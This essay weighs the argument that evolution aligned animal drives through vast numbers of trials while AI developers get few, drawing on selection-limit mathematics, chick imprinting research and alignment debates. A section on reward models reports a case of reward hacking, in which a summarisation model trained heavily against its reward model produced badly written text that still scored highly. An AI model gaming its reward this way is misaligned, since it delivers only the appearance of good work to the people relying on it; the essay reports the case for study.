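# Evolution's many trials and the few attempts of AI developers

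## The argument that evolution had many tries and AI developers have few

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common according to how many offspring their carriers leave. Over very many generations, it produced animals that eat when they run short of food, flee from danger and look after their young, mostly without instruction. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly want a system that keeps to certain ends, even in situations that nobody foresaw. Getting a system to do so is called the alignment problem. Some writers on alignment argue that developers should expect to do worse than natural selection, because it went through an enormous number of failed designs before it produced drives that work, while developers will get only a few attempts at a very capable AI system.

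A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, gives the usual reason for comparing AI with evolution: evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of optimisation produced a general intelligence inside it. That makes evolution worth studying, but it is only one example.

### Selection and innate drives

Selection has no foresight or goal, so words such as "try" and "design" are shorthand when people apply them to it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) describes each round of selection. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities.) Animals learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them, but when they die, what they learned is lost. The next generation inherits a slightly different mix of traits, because some animals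 left more offspring than others.

A useful variant can spread slowly. Suppose one animal in a thousand carries it, and carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent a generation, so the variant needs about 700 generations to reach half the population.

In this comparison, a trial is a test of one design, and its result can affect the next design. For evolution, a trial is one organism's life. For AI developers, it may be a small experiment, a months-long training run or a product release, so a count of their trials means little unless the reader knows which of these it includes.

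An innate drive is a motive, such as hunger, whose basis is genetic. Experience can refine it but does not have to create it. Natural selection tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. Drives respond to proxies for fitness rather than to fitness itself. These proxies are easily detected signs that were associated with fitness in the past, as a sweet taste was with calories.

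The gap between fitness and its proxies underlies a better-known argument about evolution and AI, which readers easily confuse with the one about numbers of tries. According to this better-known argument, evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI system that developers optimise for human values may not end up pursuing them. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this, saying that the claim about optimisation for fitness is technically incorrect shorthand and that the remark about contraception is at least misleading. However that dispute is resolved, the argument from numbers of tries needs its own assessment, because it starts from the premise that evolution did rather well and concerns how many tries that success took.

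### Training and reward

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers define a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. A program then works out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent and is written w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. A training run is one complete process of adjusting a model's weights in this way on chosen data and rewards.

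Developers use rewards to train a model when there is no correct answer for it to copy. The model acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Something similar seems to happen in animals. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* recounts that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. So the comparison between genes that equip a brain with rewards and developers who equip a model with them has some factual basis, though a parallel in some neurons falls well short of showing that brains and models learn alike.

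For language models, the score often comes from a second network, called a reward model. In *All of Stephen McAleese's Comments + Replies*, McAleese quotes the method from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers took a working language model, added an output layer that gives a single number, and trained it to predict which of two summaries a person would judge better. They then trained another model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

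That number is also a proxy. One text in the experiment came from a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. After moderate training against the reward model, the system still wrote a sensible sentence about him. When the researchers let training move it much further from its starting point, it wrote of a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and continued in the same style. McAleese cites the result as a case of reward hacking, in which the system found text that scored well despite being terribly written.

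### Why a learned concept has no address

A learned concept is a category that a brain or a model forms from experience. It is hard to attach a motive to a learned concept because its location inside the brain or model is not fixed beforehand.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, explained the difficulty in a July 2022 essay. Suppose developers want an AI system that values trees. They might let it learn about the world, then score each situation by how many trees the system believes there are. This requires a program that reads that number from the system. Nobody can write the program before training, because the system does not yet have a concept of a tree and nobody knows which circuits will encode one, or in what form.

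Turner argued that the genome faces the same obstacle. A person's concept of death will probably not form at any predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. By contrast, development reliably puts the nerve cells that leave the retina in a predictable place, so a simple detector for cute faces could connect to them and trigger a reward.

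In an appendix, Turner asked whether evolution nevertheless had an advantage over developers in dealing with this. "Yes, and no," he answered. Evolution had many tries but is "dumb". Developers have few tries at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the intellectual range of a person, but they can plan by picturing the consequences of a design before they build it. He added that they cannot run lots of similar AGIs and keep the ones with the right effects on the world.

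Turner did not think that evolution's many tries had given it a way to locate concepts in the brain. He argued that a genetically specified circuit could not rely on finding a concept in the same relative position in everyone's brain, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked for the concept of a person where sighted people keep it would miss it in a blind person, and blind people would then fail to care about others in whatever way depended on that circuit. He allowed that selection might have found some other detector, given enough time, and put the chance below 4 per cent. His estimate later moved to 8 per cent, then to 3, and in October 2024 to 30, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training technique that seems able to steer what a network learns into roughly chosen regions. Estimates that move this much are hunches, but they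 show that someone can accept that evolution had many tries and still doubt that those tries solved the problem developers now have.

### Two comments that state the argument

Turner mentioned the number of tries in passing. Two commenters, in separate online discussions, made an argument of it.

One statement of the argument came in response to a 2022 blog post, *Human sexuality as test case for alignment*. The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, as *human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*. It presents the sex drive as an impressive feat of evolution. The drive switches on around puberty, after a decade of learning that the genes could not control. People generally want sex before they have had it, and the desire attaches to particular people. The author assumes for the sake of argument that the "target" was heterosexual, child-bearing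 sex and puts the success rate above 95 per cent, but grants that modern birth rates have largely cut the link between sex and children.

The commenter guessed that such reliability comes from trial and error. The limbic system, the brain structures that the comment credits with motives such as the sex drive, is much older than the neocortex and probably evolved this way over millions of years. The commenter suggested that perhaps developers should also use trial and error, testing and adjusting the motives of systems weaker than AGI. But the commenter also raised an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He had pointed out that nobody can iterate on a dangerously capable system if each mistake is fatal. Developers would then have to carry over lessons from weaker systems or solve the problem by theory beforehand. The reply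 was that developers need not repeat evolution's search if they can study its result and copy it.

The other comment was part of an argument about whether evolution aligned humans well or badly. The commenter argues that evolution never got people to want genetic fitness itself. Instead, it gave them goals that were easy enough to instil and worked well enough, at least until processed food, pornography and birth control arrived. Even for those modest goals, the commenter says, evolution had "millions or billions" of "training runs", with little chance that a failed one would cause a global catastrophe.

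This version states the argument better because it considers whether the attempts are safe as well as how many there are. But it doesn't separate the two, and a developer might have thousands of harmless attempts and then one that could end everything. Neither commenter counted anything. The "millions" in the first comment are years, which are not the same as trials, and those in the second are a loose guess at the number of runs.

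The reply to the second commenter was that genetic fitness is hard for any learner to pursue, since the feedback is sparse and much of it arrives after death. Food, sex, love and revenge give plenty of feedback within a lifetime. On this view, we should expect evolution to have ended up with values that are easy to learn, and its success suggests that alignment is easy, however many generations it took. The commenter objected that some people do care about remote and abstract things, such as the very long-run future. The response was that culture took thousands of years to produce such concerns, and that developers could train an AI system to imitate the thinking behind them. That may be so, but it would mean that easy feedback does not explain every human value, and developers may well want an AI system to care about things as remote and abstract as the far future.

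### The premises

Neither comment spells the reasoning out in full. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Evolved drives work as well as they do because selection went through a great many failed trials.
2. Developers face a comparable design problem: they too must give a learning system motives that concern concepts it has not yet formed.
3. Developers have far fewer trials.
4. Nothing else that developers have makes up the difference.

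If all four hold, developers should expect to do worse than evolution did. This does not imply that alignment is impossible, but evolution's own results were imperfect, so doing worse could still be very bad.

Three differences between developers and natural selection count against the argument, though they don't all affect the same premise. The first is that developers can look inside a trained network for the concept of a tree after it has formed, whereas selection responds only to how organisms fare. This weakens premise 4, since one trial that developers can examine from the inside may be worth many that show only success or failure. It would also weaken premise 2 if the search became dependable, because developers would have less need to know in advance where a concept will form. Turner thought the search was hard. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* warns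 that whatever untangles a model well enough for people to aim it will probably also make it more capable.

Developers can restart training from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and use different data or rewards. An animal cannot go back to the age of two and grow up differently. This bears on premise 3, because counting only finished models undercounts the developers' trials. However, ten runs from one checkpoint all start with whatever flaws it has.

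Developers also pick the training data, decide what to reward, and compare candidate models with a purpose in mind. Turner set this kind of planning against evolution's many tries. The post on sexuality likewise says that developers have more control over an AI system than evolution has over humans, especially after deployment. Deliberate choice counts against premise 4, provided that developers can tell a good model from one that only looks good.

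The reply about easily learned values challenges premise 1, though none of these differences do. If food and sex were easy targets, the long search may explain less of the success than the argument requires. McAleese criticizes premise 2, noting that the genome has about 1 gigabyte in which to encode the brain's reward function, while a reward model with some 25 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes. Unlike the genome, such a model also starts out as a trained language model, so many of the relevant concepts exist before anyone attaches a reward to them. But capacity doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the gymnast's summary came from training against a reward model that had also started out as a language model.

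A sensible way to judge the argument is to first count the trials on each side and then ask how informative each one is, since a million uninformative trials may be worth less than a hundred informative ones. The next step is to adjust for developers' ability to inspect, restart and choose. The last is to separate any failure that would rule out another attempt from those that developers can survive and learn from.

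## Counting evolution's trials and what they could teach

The commenter who credited evolution with "millions or billions" of "training runs" did not define a run. A run could be a generation or a single animal's life, and the two counts can differ by a factor of a million for the same animals over the same period.

Each generation can build on the last, so generations are the nearest thing evolution has to successive versions of a design. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations in the past half a billion years, or one every five years. A line of small, fast-breeding animals would have had several times as many.

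The animals alive in one generation are trials that run at the same time. For humans, Worden cites an estimate of about 10,000 breeding individuals at some point in the past 200,000 years. He dates the rapid growth of the human brain to the past 2 million years, which is 100,000 generations at 20 years each. (Worden writes 10,000, but that would make a generation last 200 years.) Multiplying the number of generations by the number of animals alive at one time gives the number that ever lived. For the longer line of descent, the table uses a guessed population of a million.

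| Line of descent | Generations | Breeding animals at one time | Breeding animals that ever lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals leading to humans, past 500 million years | 100 million | 1 million (assumed) | 100 trillion |
| Humans and their forebears, past 2 million years | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

These totals leave out animals that died before breeding. If half of all animals born did, the true number of lives is double the total. The human row also uses a single population estimate for a period in which numbers must have risen and fallen.

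Only lives within one interbreeding line belong in the count, because a trial's result must be able to affect the next design. Once the ancestors of sharks and mammals had stopped interbreeding, a useful variant in a shark could not spread to mammals. Counting every vertebrate that ever lived would therefore give far too large a figure.

### Why one life reveals so little

Most of the 100 trillion lives had next to no effect on later designs, so the total is a poor measure of how many trials evolution could run before a design had to work.

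An animal lives or dies with all its traits together. Suppose a young antelope inherits a slightly better-judged fear of open ground and a slightly weaker heart, and a lion catches it. The improved fear is lost along with the weaker heart. Or perhaps neither trait mattered, and the antelope just happened to be standing nearest the lion.

This kind of luck outweighs small advantages. If carriers of a variant leave 1 per cent more offspring on average, and the number of offspring varies between animals as much as chance alone would produce, a comparison would need about 20,000 carriers and 20,000 non-carriers for the true difference to be even as large as the typical sampling error. New variants are especially exposed to luck because they start from a single copy. In the standard model, a new variant with a 1 per cent advantage has roughly a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population.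 Otherwise it dies out, and the same useful mutation has to happen again before it can spread.

### A simple ceiling

One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose that M offspring are born and that a fraction p of them breed. Singling out one of the M offspring takes log₂M bits. If we know that the one we want is among the breeders, only pM candidates are left and singling it out takes log₂(pM) bits. Selection has therefore narrowed the field by

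log₂M − log₂(pM) = log₂(1/p) bits.

M cancels out, so a herd of a million gets the same figure as a herd of a thousand. The figure is 1 bit if half the offspring breed and 3 bits if one in eight does. If a pair of fish lays a million eggs and two survive to breed, it is still only about 19 bits. Worden's speed limit, first published in 1995, has the same form. He argues that if each pair has N offspring, useful genetic information cannot grow in the long run by more than about log₂(N/2) bits a generation.

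With four offspring to a pair and two of them breeding, the limit is 1 bit a generation. Over 100 million generations, that comes to at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, for the entire organism. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, estimate that 49 megabytes would hold the text of about 80 books, so 12.5 megabytes would hold about 20. That information has to cover the liver, the immune system and the skeleton as well as hunger and fear. As an illustration, Worden allots a tenth of the total to the central nervous system, and the innate drives would be some part of that tenth.

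The sum assumes that every death depended on the animal's genes. If one of the four offspring dies by accident and selection picks two of the remaining three, the yield falls to log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, and the total to 58 million.

The derivation shows how far selection narrows the choice of one parent, but Worden's limit applies a figure of that size to a whole species. Much of the later dispute is about whether that step is sound.

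### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

The idea of a limit is older than Worden's version. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that replacing one gene variant with a better one requires deaths. According to *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay on a personal website, he started from the difficulty breeders have in selecting for every quality they want at once.

In the simplest case, a fraction x of the population carries the better variant, and animals without it run an extra risk s of dying. Each generation, the extra deaths are s(1 − x) of the population, and x grows by about sx(1 − x). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/x deaths for each unit of growth in x. Adding these up from a starting fraction x₀ until nearly everyone carries the variant gives ln(1/x₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. This total doesn't depend on s, because harsher selection kills more animals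 per generation but takes fewer generations.

For a variant that starts in one animal in a million, total deaths come to about 14 times the population. Haldane also considered animals with two copies of each gene, in which one copy can mask the other, and took about 30 times the population as typical. If these deaths remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney, writing about how populations adapt to a changing environment, reports this rate as Haldane's long-term limit. It would allow some 330,000 replacements in 100 million generations.

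The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how much information these deaths yield. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) measures the information in a genetic make-up by how improbable it would be by chance. A variant carried by a fraction x₀ of the population has a chance x₀ of taking over by luck, so its takeover under selection counts as log₂(1/x₀) bits. Haldane had put the selective deaths needed for the same takeover at ln(1/x₀) times the population size. The two logarithms differ only in their base, so each population's worth of selective deaths yields 1.44 bits.

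Kimura put the loss of fitness from such replacements at 0.199 a generation, which gives 0.29 bits. He estimated that about 100 million bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This matches the 100 million bits above partly by luck. At 0.29 bits a generation, Kimura's total needs about 350 million generations, not 100 million. His figure is also an estimate of what evolution did at a "standard rate", whereas Worden's is a maximum. Kimura derived the 0.199 from a hypothesis that organisms evolve towards the lowest overall genetic burden, not from a measurement.

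Haldane's estimate of how many deaths a gene substitution requires has met several objections. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report the mathematician William Feller's argument that the true number may be much lower, because Haldane neglected the change in population size that selection causes. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* limits the problem to cases where an animal's own fitness determines whether it dies, regardless of its rivals. When animals compete for a fixed number of places, most of the deaths would happen anyway, and the better variant only changes which animals die.

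Felsenstein's own derivation agrees with Haldane's formula, but in his account the cost of selection arises only when the environment changes and a population must adapt fast enough or die out. A favourable mutation in a stable environment imposes no such cost. Many of the problems that innate drives deal with, such as running short of food, are as old as animals, so Haldane's 300 generations is a poor guide to how fast selection could have improved the way animals handle them.

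### MacKay's case for sex

The Cambridge physicist David MacKay made the most direct challenge to the one-bit limit, in a 1999 paper and later in a textbook. Worden quotes MacKay's model at length to attack it. In the model, each animal has a genome of G positions, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

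If mutation is the only source of variety, the population gains up to about 1 bit of information per generation, in line with Kimura and Worden. If parents also mix their genes (recombination), the gain is on the order of √G bits, where G is the number of positions in the genome. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is around 10,000 bits per generation.

In a population with random genomes, the average animal has G/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of about √G/2. Killing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Without recombination, the descendants of the best few animals soon take over and the population becomes uniform, so progress has to wait for new mutations. With recombination, each child inherits some good positions from both parents, so the children vary about as widely as before, around a higher average, and killing the worse half again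 raises the average by nearly as much. At that pace, a genome of 100 million positions would be close to perfect within some tens of thousands of generations.

Recombination also eases the antelope's problem. Over generations, it separates the variant for useful fear from the one for a weak heart, so each appears in many different animals and its average effect can show.

Worden has two objections to MacKay's approach. First, MacKay counts "good" positions in the genome, though nobody looking at a real genome could tell which they are. Worden thinks the measure should be how far selection has fixed the animal's traits. By his measure, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. Second, he argues that fitness does not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like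 a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

The point about zeros is good, but the point about products proves less than Worden thinks. If each good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, the animals with the most good variants are still the fittest, and selection picks the same animals as it would if the effects added up. MacKay's assumption fails when a variant is good in one animal and bad in another because their other genes differ. The assumption therefore seems a fair approximation for adjusting something that already exists, such as how strongly an animal feels hunger, but a bad one for building a new organ from parts that are useless separately.

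Worden also gives an example meant to show that recombination can't help much, in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits, each worth 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the first step by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for half the population to have it. Ten steps take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This calculation assumes that the steps spread one after another. That is right if each step is useless without the one before, but if each step helps regardless of the others, a population that recombines can spread all ten at once, and the rate is ten times higher. Worden grants that others might find flaws in this example, and that his 1995 proof was not rigorous either.

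### Why the limits disagree

Three researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria have since proved a more general limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by comparing two versions of the same population, one under selection and one in which only chance and mutation operate. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information is

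D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

D is zero when selection makes no difference to what happens, and 3 bits when selection guarantees an outcome that would otherwise have had a one-in-eight chance.

They show that D can grow by at most k × N × C per generation, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies among the animals, and k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If a fraction p of the offspring breed, C is exactly log₂(1/p). So the simple ceiling is correct for the choice of one parent, but a population of N animals involves N such choices, or 2N with sex, and a slight bias in each can add up. The general limit is about N times Kimura's and Worden's.

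A population gets near this higher limit only if selection on each variant is weak. Hledík and colleagues consider a useful variant that begins as one copy in a population of 100. By luck alone, it would spread to the whole population one time in 100, so guaranteeing its success is worth log₂100, or about 6.6 bits. If only the carrier breeds, success is guaranteed, but C is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of fitness variation. Weak selection can yield up to 100 bits per unit. Under strong selection, most of the fitness variation goes into making the variant spread faster, which doesn't change its final frequency.

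Hledík and colleagues say Kimura's and Worden's limits were so much stricter because the models behind them left chance out. MacKay's higher rate fits the newer picture, because a variant at one position among 100 million barely affects an animal's prospects. Small effects are also common in real genomes, where many traits depend on a large number of genes that each do very little.

To show how fast information could accumulate, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population of 10,000 with sex and set C at a modest 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits a generation. A million generations would be enough for 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They add that this probably never happened, since some selection was likely strong and therefore less efficient, and selection could have changed direction and undone earlier gains.

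### Upkeep and tangled genes

Much of selection only preserves the existing design, by removing the copying errors that damage working genes in every generation. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post that popularised the one-bit limit, gives an error rate for mammals of about one per hundred million DNA letters copied. It applies the rule "one mutation, one death" and concludes that most selection is used to remove these errors.

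The rule is too strict for genes with small effects. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 gene positions, at each of which selection slightly favoured one variant. Each position held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they maintained 88 bits. Maintaining this information required fitness variation of 0.0012 bits a generation. When the organisms did not recombine, they kept less information with the same fitness variation.

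How genes interact also makes it hard to tell from a genome how much information selection has put into it. The human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, and selection visibly protects at least 7 per cent of it from change. Counting two bits for each protected letter gives the 49 megabytes mentioned earlier, four times the ceiling in the worked example. This doesn't necessarily refute the ceiling, because such a count can greatly overstate what selection has contributed. Peck and Waxman show this with a standard model in which every letter of a genome affects how all the others work. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and improves until no single change can help. By then selection has made only about 17 changes, so nearly all of the original random sequence remains. But changing any letter would now do harm, so every letter counts as protected and the total comes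 to 10 million bits.

Real genes interact far less than that, though more than MacKay allowed. How much information selection has put into a vertebrate genome therefore remains uncertain, but there is an upper limit. At 600 bits a generation, 100 million generations would produce 60 billion bits, but a genome the size of ours has room for only 6 billion. Over that many generations, limits on storage and upkeep would have stopped the growth well before the general limit did.

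The table counts 100 trillion lives. Even a completely full genome would hold only one bit for every 17,000 of them, and the stricter limit of Kimura and Worden allows one bit for every million. Using 100 trillion as evolution's figure in the comparison, as though each life had taught one thing, is therefore an overestimate by a factor of at least ten thousand.

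## What evolution's trials produced

Since a genome has room for only so much, a huge number of trials proves little until we know what the trials bought.

Filial imprinting is the process by which a very young animal learns to recognise its parent and stay close to it. It joins an inherited tendency to a learned concept, which is roughly what developers want to do in an AI system. Biologists have worked out much of how it happens in domestic chicks. A chick can walk soon after hatching but is in danger on its own, so it has to find its mother quickly. Its genes cannot contain a description of her in particular, because different chicks have different mothers.

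### How a chick learns whom to follow

The process starts with an innate detector for a few simple cues. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a bird will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the farmyard hen. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), a review of the chick experiments, reports that the head and neck attract them, and the face most of all. The detector is crude, so chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, a predator.

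According to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, movement and sound attract new chicks more than colour, size or shape do. Not every plausible cue is innate. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* tested one such cue, slow movement, on chicks with no visual experience and found no preference for it.

In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds chose between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. In the first five minutes, the chicks as a whole preferred the intact hen, and the breeds did not differ detectably. Over the whole test, the breeds diverged, and two of the three showed no clear preference. These differences matter because selection can improve a detector only if animals inherit slightly different versions of it.

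The detector also needs a trigger. If chicks sit quietly in a dark incubator, the attraction to hen-like objects never appears, but a little handling and some time in a running wheel are enough to bring it out. McCabe thinks the mild stress of being alone probably triggers it in nature, which would make the attraction appear just when a chick needs company.

Next comes a sensitive period in the first days after hatching, when the chick readily learns what to follow. Thyroid hormones help control this period, but extra doses cannot prolong it beyond about ten days. The timing makes up for much of the detector's crudeness. A chick will encounter many things with a head and a neck during its life, but in the first few days the one that stays close, moves and calls is nearly always its mother.

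The chick then learns what this particular object looks like. Experimenters usually measure the result with a preference score:

score = 100 × (approach towards the familiar object) ÷ (approach towards both objects).

In a typical experiment, some chicks spend time with a rotating red box lit from inside and others with a rotating blue cylinder, and then each chick chooses between the two. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means that the chick approached only the familiar object. Fifteen minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour gives about the same average score, but when the experimenters showed chicks the other object the next day, the preference weakened less after the longer training.

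Chicks learn much finer detail with more time. After four sessions of 50 minutes with one stuffed jungle fowl, they could tell it from another with similar plumage. They also go through a phase of preferring things slightly different from what they know, which may lead them to study their mother from new angles and in different lighting.

The chick must also learn that these different views belong to one bird. Researchers showed chicks two views of a model hen, alternating at a fast or a slow rate. They then rewarded the chicks with gentle heat for approaching one view and not the other. Chicks that had seen the fast alternation learned the distinction more slowly, apparently because they had come to treat both views as the same thing.

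The detector and the learning are separate mechanisms. A nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the attraction to hen-like objects intact. According to the two-process theory, the detector only directs the chick towards a suitable object, and learning produces the attachment. The two mechanisms still work together. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks form stronger preferences for objects that already attract them.

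### Where the learned concept ends up

The most informative experiments for the argument about AI concern a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). If experimenters remove the IMM from both sides of the brain before training, the chick does not imprint, but they have detected no other change in its behaviour. More sites in the IMM respond to the training object in trained chicks than in untrained ones, whether that object was the box or the cylinder.

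In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM of chicks with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 a second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

This suggests that a chick's urge to approach attaches to whatever the IMM has stored, even a rhythm that an experimenter put there. If so, the genes need to build a store in a reliable place and connect it to approach behaviour, but they don't need to specify how the brain will encode a particular hen. Turner worried that learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain, and that remains true of the individual memories in the chick's store, but the store itself has a fixed location.

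A day later, the memory can survive without the IMM if the right half of the IMM was intact after training. It is then held in some other region, which nobody has located for certain. Individual cells are also unreliable markers, so a circuit that relied on one particular cell would often go wrong. Over the first day, the number of IMM cells responding to the familiar object rises, falls and then rises again to about three times its starting level.

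### When the early environment is wrong

The arrangement depends on a normal start in life. In the laboratory, chicks have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer screens as well as on the red box. The learning worked in each case, but the chicks learned the wrong thing.

Lack of sleep can also undo this preference. In one experiment described by McCabe, chicks spent two hours with the red box. Some could then rest in the dark between five and eleven hours after training began. The others stood in wheels that a motor turned for one minute at a random point in every half-hour, and they rested later. The chicks that rested early had an average preference score of 85. The others averaged 56, close to no preference, although both groups had the same training and the same total amount of rest.

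Early preferences are strong, but later experience can shift them, so *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* goes too far in describing imprinting as irreversible. Chicks that had imprinted on a box or a cylinder showed a weaker preference for it after living with other chicks. In another experiment, researchers tested which of two objects each untrained chick liked less, then trained it on that one. The average score for the less-liked object rose from 40 to 73.

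Evolution gave chicks a rough detector, a limited time for learning, a memory store and a connection from that store to behaviour, but no concept of a mother. Chicks learn to recognise their mother because she is there while they can still learn.

### Growing up together and sexual interest

A similar arrangement may discourage animals from mating with close relatives. Animals cannot inspect each other's genes, but they can use shared upbringing as a sign of kinship. Japanese quail of both sexes preferred their first cousins to the birds they grew up with. Domestic chickens likewise prefer birds slightly different from their early companions, unless experimenters damaged their IMM shortly after they hatched. The IMM, which directs a chick towards its mother, therefore also seems to affect its choice of mate months later.

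The human version is named after the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that people who live together from early childhood feel little sexual interest in each other. The best-known evidence comes from two natural experiments. Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a small girl and raise her with the son she was to marry, and the anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples divorced more often and had fewer children than other couples. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in communal groups and rarely married one another.

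The evidence from both cases makes a reduction in sexual interest likely, but custom and circumstance could account for some of it. The Taiwanese marriages had low status, and the girls often came from poor families and had hard childhoods, which could also have damaged the marriages. Young people from kibbutzim left for military service and met many others at about the age when they might have chosen a partner. Some later told interviewers that they had been attracted to members of their childhood group. The reduction also fits the pattern in chicks, since the supposed mechanism goes wrong when unrelated children share a home.

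### Turner's three possibilities

Turner's 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, asks how genes could influence what people care about when the relevant concepts do not exist at birth. He says that at least one of these must be true:

- Genes can reach learned concepts, and developers could use the same method on AI.
- Genes can reach learned concepts, but by a method that developers cannot use on AI.
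- Genes cannot reach most learned concepts, and people's values arise in some other way.

The argument from numbers of tries depends on which of these three possibilities is true. If evolution found a usable method, developers might copy it without repeating the search. If the method works only in brains, evolution's trials produced something that developers lack. If evolution never solved the problem, its success with drives is no evidence that many trials would solve it.

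Turner favoured the last possibility. His example of people born blind is a good argument against a circuit that searches by location, but not against one that searches by activity and picks out whichever cells become active at the right moments, wherever they are.

His estimates of the chance that he was wrong concerned slightly different claims. The first, below 4 per cent, was about a circuit that detects thoughts of other people. He moved to 8 per cent after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, but that estimate was about whether genes have access to "several interesting mental events".

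He moved down to 3 per cent partly because of an old dispute about whether chicks' pecking is innate. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had said it was. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Lehrman replied that pecking develops out of movements the chick already makes inside the egg, and that calling a behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops. Lehrman's warning about the word "innate" is fair, but it is weak evidence about what genes can influence, because genes also help to shape the chick's movements in the egg.

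### Three ways genes might reach a concept

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argued in reply to Turner that evolution had solved the problem many times, by a method he calls proxy matching. In proxy matching, a simple inherited circuit responds to a sign that usually accompanies the thing that matters. At some stage of learning, this circuit is active at the same times as one developing learned circuit, and at different times from the rest. The brain uses that match to pick out the learned circuit, which then gradually takes over. The inherited circuit only has to distinguish the final concept from the other candidates at that stage, without describing the concept itself.

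Imprinting was Cannell's main example, and he extended the idea to human emotions. In jealousy, attraction might first fix a person's attention on someone. Simple detectors for smiles, laughter and eye contact might then help to identify the thought that this someone is attracted to another person. He also pointed to the kind of errors he would expect, such as anger at objects and sexual attraction to images.

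Turner doubted that any of this showed that genes reliably locate a learned concept. Cannell answered that the method's reliability depends on how normal the early environment is. The chick experiments support him on this. His accounts of jealousy and anger are much more speculative, because he fitted them to emotions everyone already knew about.

Turner made a better objection in another exchange, saying that imprinting relies on things an animal can directly see or hear, so the information was never out of reach. That is true of the detector, but a chick that has learned to tell its own mother from a similar hen no longer relies on the detector alone. Ducklings can even learn a relation. After imprinting on two objects of the same shape, they preferred a new pair with matching shapes to a new pair with different ones. A motive became attached to these learned categories without genes having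 to find them.

One commenter pointed out that this could happen in two ways. An inherited detector might label a concept, which the animal then consults when deciding what to do. Or the detector might trigger a reward, and the animal might form the concept because it helps the animal get more of that reward. Either would make a chick follow a red box. The experiment with electrical pulses fits the first account slightly better, since the researchers put the pattern directly into the store and the chicks later approached the matching light. This evidence is weak, because the stimulation itself might have been rewarding.

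Another proposal was that genes could specify a concept by examples. Suppose the genome encoded ten rough pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could look for the cells that responded most strongly to all ten. Nobody in the discussion thought that genes contain pictures of trees, but the same method might work with looser clues. For instance, death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves those who die unable to act. With enough clues like these, a circuit could find the right cells without a definition of death.

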